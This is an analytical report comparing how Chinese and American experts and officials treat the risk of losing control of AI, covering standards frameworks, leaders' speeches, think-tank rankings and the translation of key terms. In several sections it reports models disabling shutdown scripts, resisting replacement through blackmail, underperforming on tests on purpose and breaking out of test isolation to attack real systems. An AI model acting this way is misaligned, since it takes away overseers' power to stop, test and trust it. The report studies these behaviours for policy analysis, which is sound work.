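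Below the line, where systems are capable but unsafe, the paper marks a region of "red lines" for irreversible catastrophes, using the five examples from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. "Yellow lines" provide an earlier warning. Models below the yellow lines would need only basic testing, while more capable ones would need stricter checks. The paper presents the yellow lines as an addition to the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic, so on this point Chinese and American developers are working on the same method.

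The angle means little until someone chooses units for capability and safety. If capability rises from 10 to 50 points and safety from 10 to 20, the slope is a quarter and the angle is about 14 degrees. A developer could raise the angle to 45 degrees by multiplying every safety score by four, without making anything safer. The law is a useful reminder that safety should not fall behind, but checking whether a laboratory obeys it would require an agreed measure of safety.

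*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits Zhou's laboratory, which published the principle, with some of China's best safety research. But it finds that the laboratory's SafeWork-R1, a model built to be safe from the start, was not trained in an obviously different way from ordinary models.

Huang wants as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but doubts that this will happen. BAAI, however, has not produced much safety research. Huang has supported a pause in AI development, yet he also says that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. At the Beijing panel, Zhang Hongjiang said he had heard that 95% of research spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety. He asked whether safety shouldn't get 10% or 15% of research spending on AI, since AI "may also lead to human extinction".

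Others doubt that money is the main obstacle. Zeng said in April 2026 that scientists have no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang, who teaches at Fudan, considers the logic behind "superalignment" (aligning systems smarter than people) solid, but notes that many people find the proposal for a "scientist AI" too idealistic.

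In the United States, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei worries at least as much about institutions as about science. In a 20,000-word essay in January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he questioned whether society's political and technological systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he also criticised "doomerism" for its exaggerated language. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) considers the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings.

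### The American dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, American AI leaders argued publicly about a different way of losing control, by giving it up voluntarily. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI is demonstrably better at curing disease or preventing disasters, people would die if humans refused to use its judgement. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars are safer than human drivers.

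Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In 2024 Amodei had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Leaders at two of Anthropic's rivals rejected a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Wang, by then the head of AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk, by contrast, repeated his view that people would become like pet Labradors.

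Amodei responded on the day the Axios article appeared. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he said it was absurd to think he wanted people to give up their free will, and called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He took a mixed view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accepted that people might have to limit AI's role in building new AI and slow some deployments so that workers could adapt. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with Amodei's criticism of rivals who repeat slogans about human control. Axios stood by its report.

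Amodei's distinction is useful, but many decisions fall on both sides of it. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system assign intensive-care beds. Assigning one bed is a task, but deciding whether age should count against a patient is closer to governing. If every hospital uses the same system, its rule becomes public policy without a vote. Amodei said little to resolve such cases. According to The Straits Times, he did not address his earlier remarks.

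The dispute is only partly about facts. Altman and an Anthropic employee could agree that an AI makes better medical decisions but still disagree about whether people should keep the final say. The dispute also concerns the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set aside.

Huang has expressed a Chinese version of the same hope. He has described AGI as a future "guardian" of human civilisation that expands into space while people watch over the Earth. He has also predicted that within 20 years AI will be able to do anything people can do, and asked what would then be left for people. Like some of the Anthropic employees Mills describes, he seems both worried about powerful AI and attracted to a future in which it does a great deal for humanity.

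In September 2026, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* reported that American leaders were also split over calls for a coordinated slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly backed calls for greater caution that year.

### What Wasil and Durgin's collection can show

The most direct comparison of such statements is Wasil and Durgin's 2024 study. For China, they began with the Chinese term for AGI, used the results to find further terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched for these in simplified Chinese. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. For the United States, they focused on policymakers and testimony to government bodies.

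The compilation includes only statements that acknowledge extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and it explicitly does not try to describe debates about how likely such risks are. If 400 of 500 experts in one country acknowledged extreme risk and only 15 of 500 did in another, a researcher could still find seven good quotations in each, and the two lists would make experts in both countries look equally worried.

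The paper's lists are also short, with seven Chinese passages and five American ones on safety and security. Three of the Chinese passages come from a single standards document, and two of those concern forbidden political or "unhealthy" content, which has little to do with extinction. Scientists wrote the other four, including one from the paper by Liu and colleagues. Three of the American passages come from members of Congress, and the other two are from Amodei and Bengio, who is Canadian.

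Even a short list of Chinese statements about the risks contradicts the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, who told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China. Wasil and Durgin write that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars worries about existential risk, but "minority" is their impression rather than a measurement. They acknowledge that their method was subjective and left out private discussions. MIRI, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected its Chinese statements to show a willingness to coordinate, so its list doesn't measure how common the worry is either.

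### Public speech under Chinese political limits

Chinese experts speak most freely on questions that the Communist Party leadership has not settled, and the authorities sometimes tell prominent people to promote a message. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* concludes that, within these limits, what experts choose to say is some indication of what they think.

That indication becomes weaker once the leadership takes a position. Suppose 30% of Chinese AI scientists are privately worried about loss of control. While the subject is politically open, 60% of the worried scientists warn about it in public, and so do 10% of the others, perhaps to look farsighted. The chance that a scientist who gives a warning is really worried is then

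(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

or 72%. After the leadership endorses the concern, warning becomes safe and even useful, so 80% of the worried scientists and half of the others do it. The chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.41

or 41%, although nobody has changed their mind. The percentages are invented, but they show why a Chinese warning from 2015 or 2021 may reveal more about its author than a similar one from late 2026, after Xi Jinping had himself warned of AI escaping human control. An interview with the engineer Wu Hequan in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, has a headline that fits official language closely.

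Zheng's speech is harder to interpret. He had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier, and Concordia AI found no previous public comment by him on the safety of the most advanced AI. He may have been sharing a concern he had already raised with the leadership, or repeating one he had heard from them. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng probably also have a reason to choose their words carefully, since they help lead the government-backed China AI Safety and Development Association.

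Political limits can hide both kinds of disagreement. A scientist who thinks the idea of losing control of AI is absurd may not want to say so after Xi's warning, and one who wants to stop AGI research may not want to oppose a national plan to develop AI. Published views may therefore be more moderate than private ones.

American experts don't face limits of this kind, but they don't always speak freely either. Mills relied on unnamed sources for views inside Anthropic and reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared a public backlash.

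### Commercial and professional interests

Capacity's *Don’t listen to CEOs* (2026) reports that LeCun advises the public not to listen to the heads of AI companies, who have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He has a point about Amodei, who had an obvious reason to reassure investors and the public. Amodei's company, Anthropic, joined the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) notes that the shares fell below their original price six days later, when Amodei replied to Axios. But selling a product does not explain everything he says, since limits on AI research and slower deployment could cost Anthropic money.

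LeCun has a stake in the debate as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to build an alternative to language models. The company would be harder to fund if investors came to believe that language models lead to human-level intelligence. Hendrycks has ties to campaigners and also advises xAI, an AI developer.

Chinese scientists have comparable interests. Zhang Bo, for example, has a post at the security company RealAI, and Zhou's argument that safety research needs to catch up is also an argument for funding his laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reports that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, cautioned in 2023 against losing control of advanced AI. Baidu was developing large models at the time. Li Hang's employer, by contrast, would benefit if the public thought AI could never have a will of its own.

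Having an interest in the debate does not make a person's argument wrong, and the dates of their statements can show whether that interest created the opinion. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* five years before Anthropic existed. LeCun dismissed the idea that machines would want to dominate people in 2019, long before he founded AMI Labs, though he was then chief AI scientist at Facebook and had an interest in defending that company.

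## Chinese official documents and policy research on loss of control

Chinese scientists' warnings about loss of control became harder to interpret once China's leaders began giving the same warnings. Official texts show when that happened and how far the government has moved from warnings to rules. These texts differ in authority. Companies must obey laws and regulations. Most technical standards are voluntary, though officials may use them to judge whether a company has met a legal duty. Frameworks and action plans state officials' goals, leaders use speeches to set the bureaucracy's priorities, and think tanks only advise.

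Between 2024 and 2026, loss of control (失控, *shikong*) appeared in guidance, plans for standards, think-tank reports and finally Xi Jinping's speeches. No binding rule yet seems to require developers to test for it.

### The 2024 requirements for generative AI

In February 2024, TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published safety requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. TC260 told these companies to take long-term risks seriously and to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet and AI.

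The requirements are a technical document, not a law, but developers had strong reason to follow them. A binding regulation from 2023 requires companies to pass a security assessment before they launch many public AI services, and TC260's document explains how to carry one out.

Companies could ignore the remark about long-term risks because TC260 attached no test to it. An annex lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Companies must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The list does not include a model deceiving its developer or copying itself. A chatbot that answered 950 of 1,000 sampled questions acceptably would therefore pass, even if it would copy itself to another company's servers given the chance.

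### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 described loss of control at more length that September, in its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project, the framework is meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic principles China had announced the year before. TC260 has issued a new version every September since. All three versions are guidance, which companies may disregard.

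At first, TC260 presented loss of control only as something it could not rule out in future AI, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The later versions are more specific:

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | Much the same could follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence | AI is beginning to improve itself, and some models have reportedly refused to shut down |
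| Principle | No separate principle on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Much the same, with the aim of keeping AI always under human control |
| Measures | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Circuit breakers, "one-click control" and final decisions by people | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

The possibility of a sudden leap in AI capabilities, which TC260 added in 2025, affects which precautions make sense. Regulators can tighten the rules as trouble develops if AI improves gradually, but they need a way to stop it beforehand if it might improve abruptly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Version 2.0 proposes circuit breakers and one-click control for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker would presumably stop a system automatically when it crosses a preset limit,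 while one-click control would let a person stop it at once.

Both measures work only if the AI system does not interfere with them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working after users told them to stop. Other models deliberately did worse in tests to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of isolation and entered real external systems to raise their scores, which resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents intruded on the AI company Hugging Face. TC260 took its examples from industry reports and concluded that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust.

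Version 3.0 classes this disobedience, like made-up answers, as a fault of models themselves. It puts AI's possible escape from human control in a different category, with harm to society and the environment. An official can therefore act against disobedient models without believing that AI might take over.

TC260 also raised the larger danger in the framework's preface, where it wrote that people should watch whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what they can predict and control. It proposed research on common rules for catastrophic AI risks, but in the same sentence it made promoting AI innovation the "first priority". The framework also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk.

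Many people outside government helped write these documents. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgements include government-linked technical bodies, leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and one of the CAC's own technical centres among the organisations behind version 3.0.

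The frameworks are therefore evidence about expert opinion as well as official policy, but weak evidence about any one contributor, since an engineer who helped with the passage on data labelling may have no opinion about self-replicating AI. But in a commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the inclusion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0.

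Sheehan and Singer also concluded that TC260 did not write mainly for foreigners, although it published an official English translation. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting at which China presented a different AI initiative. The first version had led to Chinese technical standards within months.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

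China's diplomatic texts contain less about loss of control. The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, a non-binding document with 13 points, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. One point, on safety, proposes risk assessments, testing, sharing information about threats, and research to make AI easier to interpret. Other points cover digital infrastructure, energy use and help for developing countries. The plan does not mention loss of control, although the scientists who met in Shanghai for IDAIS that month warned that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine human control.

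TC260 described the danger ten months before the plan and more fully two months after it, so the omission does not mean that officials had stopped worrying. The plan was an offer to other governments, many of which probably want access to AI more urgently than protection from superintelligence.

Experts went further that November in a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes international emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, including halting model deployment and dangerous experiments. It lists Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh first among its contributors, who also include Alibaba Cloud staff. Yet Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* points out that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia AI inferred that experts were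 driving the discussion and that top leaders had not yet joined it.

### Xi Jinping's statements in 2026

In January 2026, Xi Jinping warned of loss of control at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, but he was discussing future technologies in general. In July he gave the main speech at the World AI Conference. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and said that AI should "always remain under human control".

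A speech by Xi has no legal force, but Chinese officials treat it as an instruction. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reports in the same collection that Xi called for new laws, technical systems to monitor risks, and emergency response mechanisms. Two months later, TC260 included almost the same list in its principle on loss of control, along with the aim of always keeping AI under human control.

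On 1 September, CAC official Wang Lihong told state television that rapid gains in models' abilities were bringing "extreme loss-of-control risks". TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang named five challenges, including these risks and foreign "technological hegemony".

The frameworks of 2024 and 2025, which came before Xi's warnings, are better evidence of what experts thought than the official statements that followed.

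### What Xi may have meant

Xi's words can be read in more than one way. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI. *Kekong* (可控, "controllable"), a long-standing aim of Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology.

Arcesati sees some evidence in Xi's speech that he worries about how models behave. He distinguished "inherent and secondary risks", roughly faults in the technology and the wider harm from its use. But she does not think it is clear from the speech that China's leaders share the international AI safety community's concern about alignment.

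She also sees signs that the party has a broader idea of human control. The day before the speech, the party's leading theory journal published an essay that extended the idea to include preserving human judgement and power. This would cover passive loss of control, in which people lose authority by relying on AI even though no machine disobeys. The party also has its own authority to consider, since, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control.

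Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another consultancy, emphasises China's position abroad. Lu says Chinese decision-makers gave low priority to the safety of basic models while those models lagged behind American ones. Now that Chinese models are close to the best, leaders who want influence over global rules have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns. China also used the conference to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Schaefer considers a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance.

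Lu's explanation fits the timing of Xi's speech, but it does not account for TC260's warnings. The committee began writing about loss of control in 2024, when Chinese models were further behind, and seems to have written mainly for Chinese readers. In 2026 it also gave examples of models disabling shutdown scripts, which concern how models behave and not just China's reputation. Guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 support the broader idea of human authority. According to The Straits Times, they state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

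Xi could have had all of these motives. Arcesati suggests watching whether his speech leads to more technical safety research or merely to tighter regulation of the industry. Restrictions on open-weight models, which some media reports suggest are coming, would not clarify his motives, because China might impose them out of fear of misaligned AI or to keep valuable technology at home.

### A think tank's ranking of loss of control

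The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks in a November 2025 report. According to Concordia AI, it gave loss of control of AGI a "medium-low priority". CAICT considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

CAICT ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe harms that current systems already cause came first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries received medium priority because they do less damage but are likely and involve mature technology. Using both likelihood and maturity partly counted the same fact twice, since a catastrophe caused by AGI is unlikely soon largely because AGI does not yet exist.

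The method of combining the criteria also matters. Suppose an official scores each one from 1 to 5 and adds the scores:

| | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AGI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Chatbot data leaks | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

The leaks score much higher than loss of control because severity is capped at 5, however many people a catastrophe kills. If the official instead multiplied probability by deaths, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a billion people would count as 100,000 deaths, and loss of control would rank first. These scores are invented, and CAICT may have weighed its criteria less mechanically. But they show that a person could accept its ranking and still think AGI extremely dangerous.

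CAICT's later work makes the danger look less remote. In January 2026, its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* described foreign experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in seven of 100 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid being replaced in up to 84% of trials in one scenario. But most of the report's advice concerns everyday matters such as cleaning training data, checking for false answers and securing company servers.

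By October, CAICT had itself reproduced some of the worrying behaviour. Hu Naying, a deputy head of its AI safety governance department, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that some leading models had exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular test conditions. Hu thought a gap between AI's abilities and its safety controls had become visible, but did not think the tests proved that AI was generally out of control or that models had human-like intentions. Some of the tests reported by companies and researchers were also run without the safeguards that protect ordinary users.

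Hu wants isolated networks, because telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for disconnecting the machine. Hu also wants minimal permissions, and human approval for operations that involve money, important data or industrial equipment. These precautions would help whether a model disobeys because of a faulty goal, a badly configured test or a hacker's instructions, so people who disagree about AGI could still agree on them.

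### Chinese replies to the American warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Dario Amodei called for slower development. Chinese replies ranged from hostility to partial agreement.

The Straits Times reports that the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information systems. He seems to have been thinking more about hostile use of those models than about loss of human control over them.

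*防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (Zheng, 2026), a commentary in the business outlet Yicai, was more sympathetic. It separates facts, judgements about risk, and policy choices. It is a fact that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Whether the same could happen in ordinary use, and how much damage it would do, is a judgement about risk. Whether to pause research is a policy choice. Zheng thinks the risk deserves serious assessment, but that isolated test incidents do not justify a general pause.

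Zheng finds it strange that the companies giving the warnings kept building more powerful models, and suspects that they may be using safety to strengthen their competitive position. Zheng also criticises Americans who dismiss the danger. President Trump had rejected Amodei's proposal, and David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called such warnings doomsday talk. Zheng argues that dismissing every warning as hype would delay precautions against behaviour that researchers have already observed. Zheng favours cooperation between China and the United States on testing, early warning and emergencies, excluding model weights and trade secrets.

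As with the 2023 pause letter, rejecting a slowdown is poor evidence that someone considers AI safe.

### What binds Chinese developers and what testers measure

China's binding AI rules mainly address issues other than loss of control. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for the rules, and privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary reasons. A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a passage on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that the revision created no new duties for developers. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says that Chinese regulation of the most advanced AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) quotes Zhang as saying that this regulation relies mainly on researchers' ethical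 conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

Guidance can still put pressure on companies, because a developer that ignores it takes a risk even without breaking the law. In an interview that 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 of the framework as a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise a company.

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more specific. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. But a company could easily meet this duty with a small improvement, such as catching 61% of improper actions this year after catching 60% last year.

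Guidance can also become binding quickly. TC260 published a plan for 24 technical standards in January 2025, four months after the first framework. By October, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect. The plan also covered loss of control, proposing a guide to building safety guardrails, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing the guide (*AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Labelling is technically simpler and serves the government's existing interest in controlling information.

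The Chinese government added AI to the risks it monitors under its national emergency plan in February 2025. That September, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI incidents, but Concordia AI says they do not explicitly address the most extreme risks. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a law that would let China's cabinet suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse, and acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law.

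Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models and study the risks of advanced AI.

Chinese testing in 2025 reflected the priorities of the binding rules. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise extreme risks and malicious intentions in models, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. For example, when CAICT and Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1 model, they found sensitive material in 6% of its reasoning processes and called this a new type of content risk.

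In July 2025, CAICT assessed 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. In one part of the assessment, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Because these tests measured faulty code and misuse, a model could do well on them and still resist shutdown.

CAICT's reproduction of unauthorised attacks in 2026 suggests that testing has begun to change. Hu still considers Chinese methods incomplete on testing during development, dangerous autonomous abilities, and monitoring after release. A developer would look for early signs of loss of control in these three areas.

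### American official texts

Innovation was also the priority in American federal texts of 2025. In January 2025, Trump ordered a review of earlier AI policies, and that July the White House published an action plan with more than 90 recommendations to speed up innovation, as CAICT recounts. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The action plan recommends research on controlling and interpreting AI, but unlike TC260's frameworks it does not describe AI competing with people for control. California has gone further than either national government in creating legal duties. Its law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. These include a model evading its developer's or user's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to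 over a billion dollars in damage. Comparing only the national texts would make Chinese officials look more worried about loss of control than American ones, but the clearest legal duty to assess that risk is in California.

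## Chinese and English terms for safety, control and loss of control

Chinese officials warn of *shikong* and American researchers warn of "loss of control", but the two terms don't always refer to the same event. If experts seem to disagree only because they use words differently, better translation should clear up the confusion. It can also reveal disagreements between people who approved the same sentence but understood it differently.

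### Safety and security

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that in English, "safety" refers to preventing harm in general, while "security" often implies an opponent. An airline needs safety measures against engine failure and security measures against hijackers. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. Jonna Nyman, who studies Chinese security politics, says it can also mean "stable".

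Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and they choose differently. The title of one draft Chinese standard contains the word twice. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* translates it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety", while Wasil and Durgin called an earlier version of the same requirements "Security Requirements". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese white paper uses "security issues" for people's long-standing worries about AI. "Safety" would have fitted better, because the white paper's first example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which are meant to stop robots from harming people.

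The choice can change what a policy seems to promise. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders called for 建立人工智能安全监管制度 in a major plan for economic and social policy. These are three possible translations:

- The party's official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".
- A more direct version, from Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".
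- With the other meaning of *anquan*, it becomes "establish an AI security supervision and regulation system".

The official English version reads like a promise of safe AI, but the Chinese text is a promise only of a system of regulation. American readers may expect "safety" to involve tests for dangerous models and "security" to involve defences against hackers and spies.

Sheehan points out that the clause comes soon after food and drug safety and biological risks, in a passage that also covers disaster relief, while the party deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. He concludes from this context that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but it doesn't show which threats. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, whereas an article in the party's newspaper called for research on "frontier safety technology".

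In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville warns against assuming that *anquan* now means what Western researchers mean by AI safety. He infers that the Chinese companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge probably understood it in political terms, although some analysts had seen it as a sign of consensus with American developers. He notes that ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to the generative AI standard, which emphasizes political content. One set of sample test questions treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

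That inference goes too far, because a company that has to follow the content rules to launch a product in China can still test its models for dangerous abilities. But Colville is right that the phrase "AI safety" in a pledge doesn't show which tests a company will run.

A safety benchmark's name may not show which risks it covers. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the CAICT think tank's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update a year later reported only on hallucinations, or made-up answers. Translating *anquan* as either "safety" or "security" would not have revealed this change.

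### What "controllable" means

Chinese leaders have for years wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks the context of this phrase pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI, not to the technical safety of the systems. "Controllable" can refer to political control, a preference for domestic technology, cybersecurity (as Rebecca Arcesati notes in DigiChina), or people's technical ability to direct and stop a system.

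The Chinese term 可控 (*kekong*), "controllable", has several senses besides the technical one, which is whether people can stop a model. A Chinese power company's AI model could be controllable in every other sense, because it runs on Chinese chips, avoids forbidden political topics and is well protected from hackers, and still disable its own off switch. An American model that always stops when told to would be technically controllable, but a Chinese official might still object that Washington could cut off the supply.

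Another common phrase, that AI should always remain "under human control", sounds closer to the technical sense. A Chinese science ministry committee used it in 2021, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in 2023. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) equates controllability with human control and says that people must be able to direct, supervise, suspend or terminate a system's behaviour.

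Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), written by American experts in the same unofficial dialogue, defines controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decisions and output. It puts the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system under a separate term, governability. Comparing only the Chinese and American entries for controllability could therefore give the false impression that the Chinese experts cared more about off switches.

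### The several meanings of *shikong*

*Shikong* (失控) is an ordinary Chinese word for things getting out of control. In an entry on the term published by Tsinghua CISS, Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, distinguishes two dimensions: a system not following established rules or human intentions, and people losing the ability to manage it. The first can happen while people are still fully able to shut the system down.

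Li also cites TC260's 2025 framework, which refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern is that terrorists could use an AI model to learn how to make such weapons. English-speaking researchers would usually call this misuse, because the model may be doing exactly what its user asks.

"Loss of control" can also describe a crisis. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University writes about "loss of control and escalation" in a military confrontation between the two countries. Both governments could lose control of events even if every machine obeyed its orders. The American experts avoid confusing this with loss of control over AI by giving an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" its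 own entry.

Careless translation adds to the difficulty. TC260 called for strict prevention of 失控风险 that threaten humanity's survival and development. The English text in Li's entry translates 失控风险 as "uncontrolled risks", which sounds like any dangers nobody has dealt with. "Loss-of-control risks" would have conveyed TC260's more specific meaning.

Li suggests defining control more precisely by borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. If a company planned an AI agent's work and the agent attacked another firm's computers without being told to, the company would, by analogy, have had overall control of the agent but not effective control of the attack. Whether it lost control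 would depend on the test used, even if everyone agreed about what happened.

English readers can easily misread Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), because "secondary" can suggest that a risk matters less. 内生 means arising from within, and 衍生 means derived from something else, with no implication that it matters less. If a faulty model shut down a power grid, the fault would be inherent and the blackout "secondary", even if the blackout killed thousands of people.

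### Existential risk, alignment and general AI

生存风险, the usual Chinese term for existential risk, contains the everyday word for survival. Some writers use the term broadly. In a passage that Sheehan and Singer translate, the law professor Hong Yanqing cites the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction as an example of an existential risk. Most attacks with such weapons would not end humanity or permanently disempower it.

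对齐 (alignment) literally means lining things up, and doesn't specify what a model should line up with. The AI scientist Zhang Bo has suggested that fully aligning a language model with people would require giving it self-awareness. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he thinks this is unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence. He seems to use the term to mean making machines resemble people, whereas most alignment researchers want machines to do what people intend, which a model could do without resembling a person.

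The term 通用人工智能 is the hardest of these to translate. A translator at CSET chose "general purpose AI" over "AGI", reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human thinking. Two CSET analysts, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, disagree. They told Kuo, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They also said that Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept.

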